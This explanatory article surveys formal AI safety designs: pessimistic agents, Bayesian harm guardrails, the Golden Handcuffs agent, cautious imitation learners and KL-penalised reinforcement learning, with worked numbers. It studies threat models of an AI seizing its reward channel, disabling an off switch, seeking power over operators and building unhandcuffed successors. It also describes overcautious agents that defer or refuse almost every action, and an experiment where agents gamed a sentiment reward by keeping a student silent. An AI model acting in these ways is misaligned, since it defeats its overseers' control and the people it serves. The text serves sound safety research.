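The first corollary, which Cohen and Hutter name "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do", follows from letting E be the event of taking an action that the mentor had no chance of taking in that situation. The mentor cannot cause E, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes E before the mentor has, so E probably never happens.

The corollary requires a program that can work out, within the limits, whether the mentor's probability of taking an action is exactly zero. This is easy if the mentor is a short program. For a human mentor, the program might have to simulate the person, which would make c_E very small. Requiring a probability of exactly zero also excludes very little. If a person would spray a fuse box one time in a billion, the corollary does not stop the robot from spraying it.

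The second corollary concerns events that an agent might cause as a means to an end. For example, an agent built to accumulate reward might disable its off switch, since it can earn more while running. Cohen and Hutter call an event *possibly instrumentally useful* if the agent could ever take an action that causes it as part of a plan whose value at that moment is above zero. They prove that, with at least the probability given by the theorem, an unprecedented event within the limits is not useful in this sense by the agent's own pessimistic measure. This is because μ_E assigns zero value to everything from E onwards.

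The agent may still come close to causing E. With a discount factor of 0.9, a plan that earns full reward for ten steps and then disables the off switch has a value of about 0.65 under μ_E. The robot could start on that plan, and the theorem only guarantees that it will probably not take the final action.

### Tampering with the reward

Suppose an operator watches an agent and types its rewards on a keyboard. In one world-model, reward depends on how satisfied the operator is, and in another, it depends on which keys are pressed. Both models fit the data as long as the operator types honestly.

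An agent that believes the second model has a reason to seize the keyboard, a behavior researchers call *wireheading*. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied people, a conclusion no observation can refute. To keep the right keys pressed, the agent would also have to stop anyone from interfering. Cohen and Hutter think this could plausibly require control over all existing infrastructure.

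They give an informal argument that pessimism would help. Suppose the keyboard model has a posterior of 0.9 and the satisfaction model 0.1. Honest work has a value of 0.8 under both. Seizing the keyboard has a value of 1 under the keyboard model and 0.1 under the satisfaction model, so its average value is 0.91, and an agent that maximizes average value seizes it. Even if the average were lower, such an agent might try it to find out which model is right. With β = 0.95, both models are in M(β), so seizing the keyboard has a pessimistic value of 0.1, and a pessimistic agent keeps working.

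Seizing the keyboard would also be an unprecedented event, so the theorem covers it if β is high enough. The informal argument matters because it might work with much less pessimism. In the post about Cohen and Hutter's agent, Cohen expects it to require a much lower β than a strong guarantee against everyone's death. The argument only requires the satisfaction model to have a noticeable share of the posterior, whereas the μ_E for everyone's death may have a tiny share.

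The satisfaction model may not have even that. Human satisfaction is hard to express in a program, so a prior that favours short programs may favour the keyboard model. Cohen and Hutter write that people should take the worrying argument more seriously than the reassuring one, but do not claim to have settled the matter.

### What the guarantee leaves out

If the model class does not contain the true environment, w(μ) is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. Even if the class does contain it, the guarantee has several gaps.

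The theorem covers only actions that cause E immediately. Suppose the robot leaves a tea towel on a lit stove and a fire breaks out ten minutes later. If E is "acts while the smoke alarm is sounding", then once the alarm sounds, every possible action causes E. Every plan therefore has a pessimistic value of zero, so the robot defers to the mentor, who formally causes E. The theorem still holds, even though the robot started the fire.

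In the post about Cohen and Hutter's agent, Cohen points out that designers can instead consider the event "takes an action that eventually causes a fire with at least a given probability". This event happens as soon as the robot walks away from the stove, so the theorem applies to it. He adds that it may be in a different complexity class from the fire itself. A program that checks for it has to predict what will happen next, which is harder than reading the history.

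The guarantee for E also ends once E has happened. Suppose the mentor mixes the two cleaners with all the windows open, and no harm follows. The robot keeps receiving reward, which μ_E had ruled out, so the posterior of μ_E drops to zero. Some protection remains, because "mixes them with the windows closed" and "mixes them for the second time" are events that have not happened yet. But these events take longer to describe, so they have a smaller c_E, and the robot needs more pessimism to guard against them.

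The guarantee therefore depends on a mentor who does not cause catastrophes. The mentor does not have to recognise them, which is an advantage over methods in which a supervisor watches the agent and steps in. Cohen and Hutter observe that a supervisor may not recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if the supervisor would never have taken those actions. But a mentor who is safe alone may be less safe when taking over from the agent. If the robot pours bleach into the drain and then defers, a mentor who did not see this may add ammonia and produce toxic gas. Ebtekar and Cohen raise the same concern about their own agent, whose mentors must act in situations that other policies have created.

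The proof does not require E to be bad. If the house fills with gas and nobody has ever broken a window to let it out, there is a μ_E for breaking the window too. Cleaning the whole house in under an hour is also a simple event, and if no mentor has ever done it, a sufficiently pessimistic robot will probably never be the first to do it. This makes it harder to have both a strong guarantee and an agent that outperforms its mentor.

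### Would an agent safe enough to trust be useful?

In his post about the agent he and Hutter designed, Cohen admits that he does not know how useful it would be at a level of pessimism where people could be confident it was safe. Rohin Shah replied with a comment intended for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research. He thinks people underrate the point that we could avoid existential catastrophe just by making sure that AI systems do nothing extreme in new situations. But he doubts that a method that takes no account of human values can be both safe enough to rule out every catastrophe and useful enough to replace other AI techniques. He writes that if β is high enough for people to trust the agent, it may always defer to its mentor.

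Taken literally, this conflicts with the proof that the probability of deferring goes to zero for every β below 1. But the proof does not show how long this takes, and a rough calculation suggests it could be extremely long. The model class includes world-models that match the true environment until step T and then give zero reward whatever the agent does. If the model for step T is still in M(β) at that step, every plan has a pessimistic value of zero and the agent has to defer.

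Suppose the model for step T has prior w(μ) divided by T(T + 1), and the designers choose β to bound the probability of failure at 1 per cent for an event with c_E = 2⁻ᵏ. As long as the posterior of the truth is no lower than its prior, the agent has to defer at every step until about step 10 × 2^(k/2).

| Length of the test for E | c_E | Steps before the agent can act | Time at one step per second |
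|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 10⁻³ | 320 | 5 minutes |
| 40 bits | 10⁻¹² | 10 million | 4 months |
| 100 bits | 10⁻³⁰ | 10¹⁶ | 360 million years |

A hundred bits is about as much information as a dozen typed characters. The exact figures depend on the assumed prior. The designers could shorten the wait by shifting weight from these models to ones in which dangerous events end in zero reward, but then they would have to know which events are dangerous. On these assumptions, Shah is right for practical purposes, at least for events that are complicated to describe.

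High pessimism also makes the agent harder to approximate. If 1 − β is 10⁻⁸, the agent must take into account a world-model with a posterior of two in a hundred million. Probabilities accurate only to one part in a thousand are too imprecise to determine whether to include that model. Cohen thinks people may never find a practical approximation that keeps the safety results. He expects the most powerful approximations to use current machine learning in place of exact Bayesian reasoning and planning.

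### A guardrail that needs a definition of harm

The agent would not have to treat good and bad novelties alike if somebody told it what counts as harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach and proposes a *guardrail*, which checks each action an AI system is considering and rejects it if the risk of harm is too high.

The guardrail has a posterior over *theories*, which play the same role as world-models. Each theory gives a probability for H, a yes/no variable that records whether harm occurs. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A vote could go wrong if that member is in the minority, so the guardrail uses the highest probability of harm that any credible theory gives. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and treats a theory as credible if its probability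 is at least a fraction α of the sum of its own and those of all the theories ranked above it.

In the solvent example, the three theories have probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. Suppose only the third predicts a fire, with probability 0.5. The average risk is then 1.5 per cent. With α = 0.02, the third theory is credible, so the cautious guardrail sets the risk at 50 per cent. If the limit is 10 per cent, a guardrail that uses the average risk lets the robot use the solvent, but the cautious one does not.

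Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the true risk of any action at any step. The proof uses the same kind of limit on how far the posterior of the truth can fall, but it does not need a μ_E, so the condition on α does not involve c_E. With a prior of 0.001 for the truth and a δ of 1 per cent, α has to be below 10⁻⁵, whereas the pessimistic agent needed a 1 − β of 10⁻⁸. The guardrail also covers repeated harms and allows novel actions unless some credible theory assigns them too much risk.

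The guardrail requires somebody to specify harm. Bengio and colleagues assume a specification, which may be in ordinary language rather than a formal rule, and treat any ambiguity in it as uncertainty between theories. They leave the process for supplying data about harm to future work. The guardrail can catch unforeseen ways of causing harm, but only the kinds of harm that the specification covers. If the specification leaves out toxic gas, the guardrail will not reject an action for producing it.

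The true theory must also be among those the guardrail considers. Bengio and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise, using a learner that observes flips of a fair coin but gives weight only to two theories, each of which says the coin is biased. Suppose the first theory says it lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the second says it lands tails 90 per cent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. The learner keeps swinging between near-certainty of one theory and near-certainty of the other.

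They tested the guardrail in a simulated game with ten possible actions, in which a hidden string of ten bits determined the average rewards. All 1,024 possible strings were equally likely at the start. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the game exploded and the episode ended, so the agent's goal conflicted with its safety. Each episode lasted up to 25 steps, and the agent played 10,000 episodes under each guardrail.

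When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. It rarely rejected anything when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. A 99 per cent guarantee in this game would require α to be below about 10⁻⁵, which would make the guardrail overcautious. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's design, might help.

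Tampering is a problem for the guardrail too. Under one theory, H means that harm has occurred, and under another it means only that somebody has recorded harm. While the records are accurate, no data can distinguish the two theories, so both are probably credible if α is small enough. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can reject the first attempt. But once the records are false, they count as evidence for the second theory, and the first theory, which is true, may lose its influence.

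## Golden Handcuffs: making the agent fear losing what it has

In April 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen proposed an agent they call Golden Handcuffs. It chooses actions by ordinary expected value, averaged over all its world-models, and is cautious because of its beliefs about how bad rewards can get. Unlike the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed, it doesn't need anybody to define harm, and unlike Cohen and Hutter's agent, it doesn't have to search for the worst plausible world-model.

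### A loss that never comes

The true environment gives rewards between 0 and 1, but some of the agent's world-models predict rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number that the designers choose. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects them to continue, so trying something new can gain it very little and might, for all it knows, lead to a reward of −L. The agent is like an employee in golden handcuffs, whose pay is so generous that they dare not leave.

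The designers could instead leave the agent's range at 0 to 1 and compress the true rewards into the top of it. An L of 99 then corresponds to true rewards between 0.99 and 1.

In the solvent example, a 3 per cent chance of a fire did not deter a robot that maximised average value. If the world-model with the fire predicts a reward of −L from the fire onwards, the average value of using the solvent becomes 0.845 − 0.03L. That is lower than the 0.6 for scrubbing when L is above about 8, and it is roughly −2.1 when L = 99.

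Averaging also removes an oddity of Cohen and Hutter's agent, which could make a different decision when designers replaced one world-model with thirty near-identical versions. If the thirty versions split the original's probability, together they contribute the same amount to the average as the original did.

### When a mentor takes over

Before each action, the agent works out V\*, the expected value of the best policy available to it. If V\* is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the action. Suppose p is the probability that every reward from now on will be −L, whatever the agent does. All other futures are worth at most 1, so

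V\* ≤ (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)p

With L = 99, a p of 2 per cent lowers V\* to −1 and a mentor takes over. A p of two in a million has the same effect if L is one million.

A single dangerous option doesn't set off this trigger if the agent has a safe alternative. The robot with the solvent in reach has a V\* of 0.6 because it can scrub, so it scrubs without asking. It hands over control when even its best plan looks bad, for example just after something happens that it has never seen before.

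A mentor also takes over at random times, which lets the agent learn from strategies it would not try on its own. If the agent is acting for itself at step t, a random takeover starts with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts about ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the probability at step one million is 1 per cent and a takeover lasts about 230 steps, so mentors still act roughly 70 per cent of the time. Their share falls to about 26 per cent around step one billion and 4 per cent around step one trillion.

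The agent can have several mentors, and it picks among them at random with fixed probabilities. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's agent, it has no hypotheses about how a mentor behaves and never estimates whether a mentor would do better. This makes it simpler, but it will sometimes hand control to a mentor who has nothing to teach it.

### Which moments count as novel

The agent's model class contains every probabilistic world-model whose predictions a computer can at least approximate from below. Its prior gives a weight of 2^(−k) to a world-model that takes k bits to write as a program. Without the mentors and the possible −L, the agent would be AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent earns a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments with these weights.

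Ebtekar and Cohen use *stopping complexity* to identify the moments when their agent will expect disaster. Vovk and Pavlovic (2016) introduced the idea in *Universal probability-free prediction*. The stopping complexity of a moment is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning, without looking ahead, and halts at exactly that moment.

*Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* (Andreev, Posobin and Shen, 2017) compares this to telling a driver which exit to take on a long road. "Take exit N" requires about log₂ N bits, so the message gets longer as the exit gets further away. "Take the first exit after the first bridge" stays the same length however far the bridge is. "Take the last exit before the bridge" is not allowed, because the driver cannot see the bridge in time.

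A moment with a short program is unusual because few moments can have one. A program halts at most once in a history, and there are fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than n bits. As Andreev and colleagues note, fewer than 2ⁿ moments in a history can therefore have a stopping complexity below n. Even if the household robot runs for a century, fewer than 1,024 of its moments have a stopping complexity below ten bits.

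A program that halts when the robot scrubs a worktop picks out only the first scrubbing. To halt at the 5,000th, it must also contain the number 5,000, which takes about 12 more bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends. But if nobody has ever mixed bleach and ammonia, "halt when ammonia follows bleach into the drain" picks out the first mixing without any number. In general, if K(E) is the length of the shortest program that tests for an event E, the first occurrence of E has a stopping complexity of at most K(E) plus a constant.

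A moment can be novel by this measure even when nothing interesting happens. The number one trillion has a short description, so a short program can halt at the trillionth step, even if the robot spends that step scrubbing.

### Why the agent expects disaster at those moments

The proof of the safety theorem joins two programs into a single world-model. The first simulates an ordinary world and produces observations and rewards. The second reads the resulting history, and once it halts, every later reward is −L.

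Until then, the joint world-model makes the same predictions as the ordinary simulation, so no observation counts against it. When the history reaches a point where some k-bit program halts, the agent must therefore give permanent disaster a probability of at least 2^(−k), reduced by a constant factor for the instructions that join the two programs. If L is large enough, V\* falls to −1 and a mentor takes over.

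The same reasoning applies to an action the robot is only considering. If pouring the ammonia would complete a novel event, the value after pouring is at most −1. The agent acts for itself only when its best option is worth more than −1, so it does not pour. Ebtekar and Cohen conclude that the optimising policy, meaning the policy the agent follows when no mentor is in control, never triggers E before a mentor does, provided that

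L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

The constant C is the same for every event. The result covers any event that a program can decide, however long the program takes to run, whereas Cohen and Hutter's theorem covers only events that a program can check within set limits.

It also improves on the earlier theorem because its guarantee has no probability of failure, whereas Cohen and Hutter's agent only *probably* never causes the first E. The required L does not depend on how complicated the true environment is. Cohen and Hutter's disaster model had to copy the true environment, but here the ordinary simulation can be any world-model, so the disaster versions together hold a fixed share of the mixture. The safety proof does not assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, although the results about performance and deferral do.

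After the first occurrence, the protection fades gradually. Suppose an event has a 20-bit test, C is set to 0 for illustration, and L is 2³⁰, which is 1,024 times the minimum. The optimising policy then cannot cause any of the first 37 occurrences, so mentors would have to cause the event 37 times before the agent could do so on its own.

Like the earlier theorem, this one covers only actions that immediately complete the event, so it does not rule out the robot leaving a tea towel on a lit stove.

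### An average that acts like a worst case

Golden Handcuffs takes an average and Cohen and Hutter's agent takes a minimum, yet both avoid unprecedented events. *Take over my project*, an informal forum post about an unfinished project, suggests a general reason. If an algorithm's inputs come from a universal distribution, in which simple inputs are exponentially more likely, its average performance is of the same order as its worst-case performance. The worst input for a fixed algorithm has a fairly short description in terms of the algorithm itself, so it keeps a fixed share of the probability. The post speculates that this might explain why worst-case rules seem reasonable under Knightian uncertainty.

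The fixed share can be tiny, however, so in Golden Handcuffs L has to be large enough to make up for it.

### How large L has to be, and what that costs

If C were 0, an event with a 20-bit test would require an L of 2²⁰, or about one million. Twenty bits is less than three typed characters, and each further bit doubles the required L. The real C is unknown and depends on the programming language that defines the prior. If C were 50, every L would have to be about 10¹⁵ times larger.

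A larger L makes the agent defer more often. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if the true environment has prior weight w(μ) and never gives a negative reward, then

expected number of safety deferrals ≤ L / (1 − γ) × ln(1 / w(μ))

For an L of 2²⁰, a discount factor of 0.99 and a prior weight of 2^(−100), the bound is about 7 billion steps, or 230 years at one step per second.

The figure of seven billion deferrals is an upper bound, not a prediction. The proof limits how often the agent can wrongly expect a negative reward. Each time the agent assigns some probability to a negative reward that does not come, the weight of the true world-model grows relative to the others, and it can grow by a factor of at most 1/w(μ) in total. As a result, the probabilities of negative reward that the agent assigns over its whole life, weighted by the discount factor, add up on average to at most ln(1/w(μ)) /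 (1 − γ), or about 6,900 in this example. Each safety deferral adds at least 1/L, about one millionth, to this sum. There could be seven billion deferrals only if nearly all of them added about that minimum. If the agent gave disaster a probability of 10 per cent whenever it deferred, there would be at most about 69,000 deferrals.

The safety theorem also implies a minimum. "The robot has taken an action" is about the simplest possible event, so the first few thousand steps count as novel only because they come early. The table gives both limits, using the same discount factor and prior weight for each and setting the constants to 0.

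| Length of the test for E | L | First steps that mentors must take | Upper bound on expected safety deferrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,000 | 37 | 7 million |
| 20 bits | 1 million | 6,500 | 7 billion |
| 40 bits | 10¹² | 1.2 billion | 8 × 10¹⁵ |

The last two columns differ so much that the theory gives little idea of how much help a real agent would need. But for a 40-bit event, even the minimum is 38 years at one step per second.

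### Keeping up with the best mentor

Unlike Cohen and Hutter's agent, the Golden Handcuffs agent has a proven rate of catching up, and it competes with the best of several mentors. Ebtekar and Cohen define the gap at each step as the amount by which the value of the best mentor's policy exceeds the agent's own value. They prove that the expected sum of the squared gaps over the first T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3) ln T. They also prove that the expected number of steps with a gap of at least ε grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), so these steps become a vanishing share of the total. Neither result covers mentors whom the agent almost never selects.

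The exponent 2/3 balances the time spent in mentor periods against the error from having too few of them. If the agent starts mentor periods with probability t^(−a), it spends about T^(1 − a) of the first T steps in them, up to a logarithmic factor. A larger a means fewer periods and less information about what mentors can achieve, and the resulting error grows as T^(2a). The time and the error both grow as T^(2/3) when a is 1/3, the value Ebtekar and Cohen chose.

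But the bound also contains a factor of about L². Each squared gap is at most 1, so the sum cannot exceed T, and a bound above T is uninformative. With one mentor and the same discount factor and prior weight as before, the bound stays above T until about 2 × 10¹⁹ steps if L is 99, and until about 3 × 10⁴³ steps if L is one million. The theorem shows that the agent catches up, but it guarantees nothing about any period that matters in practice.

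As with Cohen and Hutter's agent, the comparison starts from the agent's current position, so any guarantee against traps has to come from the safety theorem.

### Useful novelty and unsafe successors

Like its predecessor, Golden Handcuffs blocks good novelties as well as bad ones. Ebtekar and Cohen accept that the agent may be unable to reach outcomes that require superhuman performance beyond any mentor's ability. They suggest using more powerful or more adventurous mentors, if formal verification can establish that these are safe. This would help, but it shifts the difficulty to proving that a powerful policy is safe. They report no experiments and say experiments will be needed to find out whether any L gives an acceptable balance of performance and safety.

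Another concern is that the agent values each policy as if no mentor will ever take over. This gives it little reason to resist a takeover, but Ebtekar and Cohen compare it with an agent that plans as if nobody will ever press its off button. Such an agent does not bother to protect the button. It may also learn that its operators expect the button to work and would scrap a machine that ignored it, which gives it a reason to persuade them otherwise or to seek power over them. They expect, but do not prove, that Golden Handcuffs will be more robust because its trigger is internal, and a mentor can take over and redirect the agent or shut it down if something unexpected goes wrong.

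A mentor may take over too late if the agent has already built a successor without the handcuffs. Suppose the household robot installs planning software on the computer that controls the heating and the locks, and this software maximises rewards between 0 and 1. The software has no mentor and assigns zero probability to a reward of −L. If the software then does something unprecedented, the robot hands over to its mentor, but that mentor controls only the robot and may be unable to stop the software.

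Installing such software is an event, so a large enough L would prevent the robot from being the first to do it. This protection is weak if mentors often install software, because the relevant event is then "installs software that is an unsafe successor". A program that distinguishes such software from an ordinary heating controller might be very long. Ebtekar and Cohen leave mechanisms against unsafe successors to future work.

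### Replacing the ideal predictor with a learned one

No computer can run Golden Handcuffs exactly, and no program can always decide whether its safety trigger applies. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that existing machine learning could approximate the agent, because some research attributes neural networks' success to how well they approximate prediction with a universal prior. Other researchers have trained neural networks to be pessimistic about reward.

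*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) analyzes how replacing the ideal mixture with a learned predictor would affect the decision to defer in tasks of fixed length. Let b be the most that the learned and ideal probabilities of any future event can differ, under any policy the agent might consider. Values lie between −L and 1, so the agent's estimate of its best value can be off by up to (L + 1)b, plus any error in its planning. The learned agent is certain to make the same decision as the ideal one only if the ideal value is further than this from the threshold.

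With L = 99 and b = 0.01, the estimate can be wrong by 1, so the two agents are certain to agree only when the ideal value is above 0 or below −2. Designers can ensure the learned agent never misses a deferral by raising the threshold by (L + 1)b. But if b is 0.02, this raises the threshold from −1 to 1, the highest possible value, and the agent defers every time. With L at one million, b has to be below about two in a million, or the agent will never act for itself. Suwandi's formula guarantees a b that small only if the predictor's excess error in training is below about 10^(−11) bits per episode, even when the training data cover the agent's behaviour as well as possible.

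A predictor with a low average error can also be badly wrong in a rare situation, and planning tends to lead the agent to such errors. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions 20 times per episode, and its training data come from random choices. Every sequence of choices has an expected reward of 1/2 except one, which has 1/4. The predictor is right about all the others but predicts 3/4 for that one. Random choices produce the bad sequence about once in a million episodes, so the mistake adds less than a millionth of a bit to the average training error. Yet the agent picks that sequence every time, because it has the highest predicted reward.

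Suwandi proves that if a situation arises in training with probability q, the predictor's error from there on can be as large as the average training error divided by q. This matters for Golden Handcuffs because the moments when it should defer are likely to be rare.

Even an approximation that always defers at the right times could be unsafe. Suwandi's example has two equally likely worlds. The first action gives a reward of 1 in one world and 0 in the other, and the second action does the reverse. The ideal agent is indifferent and takes the first action by convention. The learned agent slightly overestimates the second action, so it takes that one. Neither defers, because both expect a reward of about 1/2, which is above the example's threshold of 0. If a reward of 0 counts as failure, the ideal agent never fails in the world where the first action gives 1, while the learned agent always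 does. This remains true however small the prediction error is. Suwandi does not present this as a flaw in Golden Handcuffs itself, but an approximation of it would need a separate guarantee for the actions the agent takes between deferrals. Finding one is an open problem.

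## Staying close to what a human would do

The agents described so far pursue reward and turn to a mentor when their prospects look poor. An imitation learner has no reward and tries only to act as its mentor would. It needs no world-models, because it has to predict the mentor's actions rather than the consequences of its own. But a single wrong prediction can put it in a situation that the mentor would never have entered.

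### An imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree

Most formal work on imitation covers environments that restart, where a driving agent, for example, would get a new car after every crash. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, design an imitator for environments that never restart. Like Cohen and Hutter's 2020 agent, it keeps a posterior over mentor-models. It uses a number α to determine which mentor-models are credible, with the same ranking rule that Bengio and colleagues later used in their guardrail.

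The imitator takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any credible model of the mentor gives it. Whenever the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator defers with the remaining probability.

Suppose the household robot finds an unlabelled bottle, and two mentor-models are credible.

| | Put it on a shelf | Pour it down the drain |
|---|---|---|
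| Model A (posterior 0.6) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Model B (posterior 0.4) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Weighted average | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Lowest | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The robot shelves the bottle with probability 0.7, pours it away with probability 0.1 and asks the mentor with probability 0.2. If model A is correct, the mentor pours one time in ten when asked, so the overall chance of pouring is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 12 per cent. An imitator that followed the weighted average of the models would pour 18 per cent of the time. If one model gave shelving a probability of 1 and the other gave pouring a probability of 1, the lowest probability for each action would be zero and the robot would always ask.

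The guarantees assume that the mentor's true policy is among the mentor-models. As with the guardrail, if α is small enough compared with the prior of the truth, that policy probably stays credible for ever. While it does, the imitator never chooses an action with a higher probability than the mentor would. An action that the mentor would never take therefore has a probability of zero. (Cohen and Hutter's 2020 agent has a similar guarantee, but only where a program can detect such actions within set limits.)

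The deferrals also matter for events that are merely rare. If the imitator defers with probability θ, each action becomes at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be with the mentor in charge. If θ is 1 per cent at each of 100 steps, any event becomes at most 1.01¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7) times as likely.

Cohen and colleagues prove a bound that holds for any number of steps and does not require knowing θ. As an event's probability under the mentor goes to zero, so does its probability under the imitator, provided that the environment and the mentor respond to an action the same way regardless of who chose it. The bound is very loose, however. With two actions, a prior of 0.001 and an α of 10⁻⁵, the bound for a single step drops below 1 only when the event's probability under the mentor is below about 10 to the power of minus 1.6 million, even though one step can at most double the probability.

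The imitator defers less often over time. The expected sum of the cubes of θ over its lifetime is finite, although it could still ask for help infinitely many times. In a simulated travel agency, the imitator chose restaurants for three clients, who left if it became clear that someone was not following their tastes. It had 531,441 mentor-models and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, on about 4 per cent of the recommendations, and no client left. The theorem's upper limit for this case is about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

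A simulation with half a million hypotheses is weak evidence about a human mentor, whose true policy might have a tiny prior. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post introducing the imitator, raised a similar objection. Suppose there are N mentor-models and N decisions, and at every decision at least one false model disagrees with the true one. At one unknown decision, all the false models agree on the same catastrophic action. The imitator must ask the mentor N times to be safe, so the number of requests grows in proportion to one divided by the true model's prior. The commenter thought this prior was probably below 2 to the power of minus 10¹⁴.

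Cohen replied that this arrangement would be preposterous in the real world, where a single observation usually eliminates a large share of the false models. The remaining false models would be ones that predict the mentor well and then deliberately go wrong. Their total probability relative to the true model's is what matters at that stage. Nobody in the discussion could bound that ratio, and one participant saw a significant chance that it was 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

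### A penalty for leaving human behaviour

The main drawback of imitation is that it cannot surpass the demonstrator, as *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025) points out. The usual compromise is to pursue reward with a penalty for departing from an imitative policy, called the *base policy*.

Developers of language models commonly do this. They first train a model to predict text that people wrote, and then train it further to earn reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that a model which maximised a learned reward alone might exploit errors in it. Developers therefore typically have the model maximise

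expected reward − λ × KL(agent ‖ base policy)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If the agent takes action a with probability p(a) and the base policy takes it with probability q(a), then

KL(agent ‖ base policy) = the sum, over all actions a, of p(a) × ln( p(a) / q(a) )

The result is in nats, each about 1.44 bits. Suppose the base policy shelves the bottle with probability 0.99 and pours it away with probability 0.01, while the agent does each with probability 0.5. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99), or about 1.96 − 0.34 = 1.61 nats. An agent that always poured would have a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. If the base policy never poured, any chance of the agent pouring would make the divergence infinite.

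That last property makes this divergence safer than some other measures. Under a limit of 0.01 on total variation distance, an agent could, 1 per cent of the time, take an action that the base policy never takes. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise reward. They consider this dangerous because the reward is an imperfect statement of what the designers want.

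### Why the penalty can fail in new situations

Their main argument is that even the Kullback–Leibler penalty is unreliable when the base policy is a Bayesian prediction of a human. Suppose the mentor would never spray the fuse box, but the predictor's training data include nobody near one, and it gives spraying a probability of 1 per cent. An agent that sprays 1 per cent of the time has zero divergence from the predictor and infinite divergence from the mentor. Training on the mentor's actions does little to prevent this, because it mainly ensures that the predictor gives high probability to what the mentor does. The predictor already does so here, since the mentor's divergence from it is only 0.01 nats.

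An agent can also use an unlikely hypothesis about the mentor to change its behaviour permanently while incurring only one penalty. Suppose one hypothesis, with a posterior of 1 in 1,000, is that the mentor will spray the fuse box at every step once the smoke alarm first sounds, and every other hypothesis gives spraying zero probability. When the alarm sounds, the agent's first spray incurs a penalty of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The predictor then updates as if the mentor had sprayed, which raises the hypothesis's posterior to 1. Every later spray has probability 1 under the predictor, so it incurs no penalty.

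The theorem generalises this example. It assumes an ideal predictor whose prior over policies, like the Golden Handcuffs agent's prior over world-models, halves with each extra bit of program. Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time, and let U be a computable function that scores the agent's history between 0 and 1, such as its total reward on that scale. For any value v below the best the agent can expect, there is a policy worth more than v whose divergence from the predictor, over the whole period that U covers, is less than

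K(E) + K(U) + K(v × ξ) + d bits

K is program length, as before, ξ is the probability that the predictor gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant. The third term is the hardest to interpret, but v can be any value below the best, so we can look for a v that gives the product a short description. If the terms added up to 30 bits, the agent could still earn close to the maximum with a limit of 21 nats on divergence for the rest of its life.

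The proof adapts the construction that protected the pessimistic agent, a copy of the true environment in which reward ended after E. For every policy the predictor considers, it also considers a copy that maximises U after E. Together these copies keep a fixed share of the posterior until E happens. This lasting doubt gave the pessimistic agent a reason to hold back, but a reward-maximising agent can exploit it.

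Neither the mentor's conduct nor the amount of training data appears in the bound. More data helps only because simple events stop being unprecedented once they occur, and Cohen and colleagues prove that some simple unprecedented events always remain. The complexity of the simplest one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent that can wait can imitate the predictor, without adding any divergence, until a simple unprecedented event occurs.

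To conclude from the theorem that the resulting behaviour is harmful, we must also assume that near-maximal reward requires something harmful, such as taking control of the reward channel, and that the agent is capable enough to find the policy. Real language models are not ideal Bayesian predictors, so whether they have the same weakness is an empirical question.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in practice using Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that had learned only to predict text. In a written conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's lines and an agent wrote the teacher's. A sentiment classifier, DistilBERT, rated how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or parts of words). Mixtral was also the base policy.

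A fixed penalty on each token didn't work. Once the agent found a strategy that got enough reward, it ignored the penalty, and when the researchers raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything useful. They therefore set a fixed limit on the agent's total divergence over the whole conversation, and designed the agent so that it could not exceed the limit. They trained three agents with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10 nats, and discarded one of the four because it learned to get much less reward than the others.

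The agents learned to say nothing, though they could also have earned reward by being kind and encouraging teachers. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and empty exchanges are short. If an ordinary exchange took 40 tokens and an empty one took 8, a conversation could fit 6 ordinary exchanges, worth at most 6 in total, or 32 empty ones, worth 16.

The agents used a large part of their budgets on the first few silences, and later silences used little more. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for even more replies. With 10 nats, the agent did not have enough budget for that switch and could not always keep the student quiet, but it used nearly all its budget to move towards silence.

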